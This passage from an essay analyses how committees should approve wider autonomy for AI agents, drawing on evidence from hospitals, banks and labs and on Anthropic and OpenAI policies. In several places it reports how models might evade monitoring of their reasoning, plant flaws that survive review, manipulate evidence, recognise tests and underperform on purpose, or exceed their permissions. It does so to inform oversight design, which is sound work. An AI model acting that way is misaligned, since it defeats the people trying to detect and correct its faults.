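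Testers can also understate a model's abilities without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its 2024 review of its own compliance that some evaluations hadn't used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, though it thought the resulting risk was low. A committee can't correct for this kind of gap if the developer hasn't noticed it.

More capable models could hide more from reviewers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, which it describes as mostly exploratory. A model in the middle tier can evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning, and can insert software flaws that survive expert review. Once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, a committee would be relying on a file that the system under review had helped to write.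 Anthropic recommends that analysts then consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

Giving every member a veto also blocks some safe requests. If each member of a three-person committee wrongly objects to 10% of safe requests, and their objections are independent, the committee will block 27% of safe requests. Wrong objections do less harm if members can send a request back with a specific question instead of rejecting it. They also do less harm when the request is for a small extension of autonomy than when it is for a product that thousands of customers are waiting for.

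### How strong the evidence is for each design

Researchers haven't run randomised trials of committees that approve AI autonomy. The evidence comes from checks in hospitals, banks and laboratories, and some of it applies to these committees better than the rest.

| Design choice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed incentives and power to refuse | Mortgage defaults at a European bank | No measurable benefit at Swiss banks |
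| Named responsibility with feedback | Randomised laboratory experiments | Committees seldom learn whether they were right |
| Written judgements before discussion | Nursing simulation and bribery experiments | Nobody has tested it on such committees |
| Access beyond the developer's file | Payment failures and the arithmetic above | Few cases, all from one bank |
| Planted test cases | Experiments that measured what checkers miss | Better evidence for measuring than for improving |
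| Fewer but harder questions | Ward observations and approval rates for agents | Other differences could explain the results |

Berg's study of mortgages, the best evidence from a working institution, supports giving a veto to someone who gains nothing from approval. But a committee member who is told only that the development team considers an agent "well behaved" is more like the Swiss reviewers studied by Brown and colleagues, who often had to rely on a loan officer's impression of a client.

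Anthropic has strict independence rules for its external reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have family or romantic relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work for AI companies. But these rules cover people who comment on a decision, not the chief executive, who helps to make it and has to keep the company competitive. The European bank gave one person both independence and the power to refuse.

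A company could do the same by giving one committee member a veto and making sure her pay and promotion don't depend on launches. Like a credit officer, she might refuse too often. To limit this, the company could require her to state what evidence would change her mind, and ask someone else to review her refusals once a year.

**Responsibility and feedback.** In the Berlin experiments, people who shared a monitoring task did about as well as people working alone if they expected feedback on their own performance. Committees rarely get such feedback, because they can't tell a good decision from a lucky one. A committee on autonomy could create some by having each member predict how many of the billing agent's changes engineers will have to undo in the first month, and how many times the agent will exceed its permissions. At 1,000 changes a month, the company would soon be able to check these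 predictions.

A committee member who expected two reversals when there were 40 has learned that she misunderstood the agent, and so has everyone who relied on her, though good forecasts of small faults don't guarantee good judgement about disasters. OpenAI has a rule that could help. When it accepts a model's risks, it records a justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If a named person had to check those conditions on a set date, she would have something specific to look for.

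Two results support asking each committee member to write down their view before hearing the others. Independent checks helped experienced nurses in the 2026 simulation, and objectors in the bribery experiments often gave in to a partner.

The evidence doesn't support banning discussion, which seemed to help the French emergency doctors. Writing down their views before the discussion might take each member an extra half an hour, so it would be worth trying even if the benefit turned out to be modest. A member might write down the chance that the agent has a serious defect, the most likely kind of defect, and the best reason to refuse approval. This would give the committee much more to discuss than a simple yes or no.

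**Access to the system.** Few studies have directly tested whether access to the system helps reviewers catch errors, but the argument for it is strong, because nobody can find a defect by rereading a document that doesn't show it. A committee member could avoid a shared false belief like the one behind the Revlon payment by choosing a random sample of the agent's logs herself, or by spending a few days trying to make the agent exceed its limits.

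OpenAI's plan for outside assessors would partly achieve this. According to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, assessors would get partial access to the company's systems and test the safeguards under realistic conditions. The company would agree the scope in advance and limit access to protect its intellectual property, so assessors might still miss problems outside that scope.

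Anthropic promises its external reviewers a Risk Report with almost nothing removed. This gives them much more information, but they are still relying on a document. Anthropic can also divide the report among several reviewers according to their expertise, as long as at least one of them reads each part. Specialists may understand their own part better, but they could miss a conflict between parts. For example, one section might argue that an agent is safe because monitoring would catch misbehavior, while another shows that the monitoring has a gap. If different people read the two sections, each could find her own section convincing.

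A company could add a known defect to some of the files its committee reads and count how often anyone notices. Anthropic learned much more from the dangerous commands it planted than from its users' approval rate. But a committee handles few cases, so its measured detection rate would be imprecise. If it caught seven of ten planted defects, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Members might also become suspicious of every odd detail, or waste days on an invented fault.

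It would be more practical to plant defects earlier, where the people and software that prepare the committee's evidence could catch them. A team could alter a test agent so that it sometimes exceeds its permissions, then see whether the evaluators report it. The team could run dozens of these tests without taking up the committee's time. In a related effort, Anthropic plans to use adversarial exercises to test its methods for auditing models.

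Checks seem to work better when people do fewer of them, though the evidence, from optional checks in Sydney and long sessions of approving Claude Code's commands, is weak. A committee that receives 40 requests a month for small extensions of AI autonomy will probably start to treat them as routine.

Reviewing small extensions together also lets the committee see their combined effect. Permissions to change billing code, read customer records and send emails may each look harmless, but an agent with all three can send one customer another's bill. The committee could leave minor changes to managers, within a fixed limit, and keep its own meetings for questions such as whether the company could notice and reverse the agent's worst plausible mistake.

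### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospitals give thousands of doses a day, and banks decide on thousands of loans a year. Decisions to widen an AI system's autonomy are much rarer, so a company can't easily find out which kind of committee works. Suppose a company makes 20 such decisions a year, and two involve a serious defect. To reliably distinguish a design that catches 90% of defects from one that catches 70%, it would need roughly 60 defects under each. Collecting them at two a year would take 30 years for each design, and the AI systems would change completely in the meantime.

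Even then, the company would have to know which approvals were mistakes. A bank discovers most of its bad mortgages within a few years, whereas an agent might leave a security flaw that nobody finds for a decade, or cause a loss that everyone blames on an ordinary software fault. The company can discover frequent, visible problems such as corrupted bills sooner, but a committee exists partly to prevent rare, hidden ones.

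People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Whether a dose is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the patient's treatment. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It clarified the definition of its new threshold for such automation in April and revised it again in July, noting that the definition had been hard to apply. If the experts keep changing the definition, two competent committee members can read the same evidence and vote differently without either having missed anything.

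It is easier to measure whether a committee followed its procedure than whether its decisions turned out well. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but the review doesn't cover how the company's decisions turned out. Like the nurses in Sydney, a committee could complete nearly every required check with little visible effect on errors.

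Unlike a syringe, the systems under review can also react to being tested. Even in the lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control, a model can recognise an evaluation when prompted to, and may deliberately perform slightly worse if told to. Reviewing such a system is more like auditing for fraud than like two nurses checking for a slip. The best evidence on detection comes from planted drug errors and letters hidden in images, so it doesn't show how well reviewers find problems that a system might be hiding.

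The committee's task is easier partly because a company can usually withdraw an agent's permission, whereas nobody can take back an injection. The committee could approve the billing agent for a month, with a limit of 100 changes a day, and then decide again based on what the agent did. That evidence would make the second decision more independent of the first than rereading the original file would. This works only for harm that the company can detect and repair in time, so permission to send money or copy customer data deserves more caution than permission to reformat a report.

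### What else a committee can do

Defenders of these committees could reply that finding defects was never their only purpose. A committee also slows decisions down, discourages careless requests, makes somebody answerable for the result, and gives outsiders a reason to accept it. It could be worth having for these effects even if it never caught a defect, and studies of detection don't measure them.

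**Delay** is valuable when new information is arriving quickly. A company that approved more autonomy for its agents in June 2026 would have wanted to reconsider in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Governments can also impose a delay. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order that gives the US government 30 days to review powerful new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft. But a delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to look for defects.

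**Deterrence** may be the most important of these effects, and it is the hardest to see. Like loan officers who drop weak applications before a review, engineers who expect hard questions about refunds may test refunds before they submit the request. The committee then finds nothing wrong, and its record looks like that of a committee that rubber-stamps requests. A company could check for deterrence by asking teams to keep dated early drafts. If requests change a great deal in the weeks before a committee meeting, the committee is probably having an effect.

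A committee can deter carelessness only if it can find errors at least occasionally, though a modest detection rate might deter a lot of it. Engineers will soon learn if nobody ever asks about refunds, just as experienced Swiss loan officers learned which parts of a rating their reviewers couldn't dispute.

Approvals should name who is accountable, because when three people approve something together, each can feel only partly responsible. Anthropic names two office holders who decide, and gives the full report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 its policy promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, so the number who see it is now less certain. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a report of a breach concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member. People inside OpenAI presumably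 know who made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers who want to hold that person to the same standard next time don't.

**Legitimacy** can be harmful if the committee hasn't earned it. The billing engineers may watch the agent closely while they think of it as an experiment, then less closely once a committee has approved it. If they used to catch 60% of its bad changes in time and now catch 30%, the company loses more from their reduced attention than it gains from a committee that catches a third of dangerous requests, at least for the agents the committee approves. The company could check for this by planting a few harmless faults in the agent's work before and after the approval and comparing how many the engineers notice.
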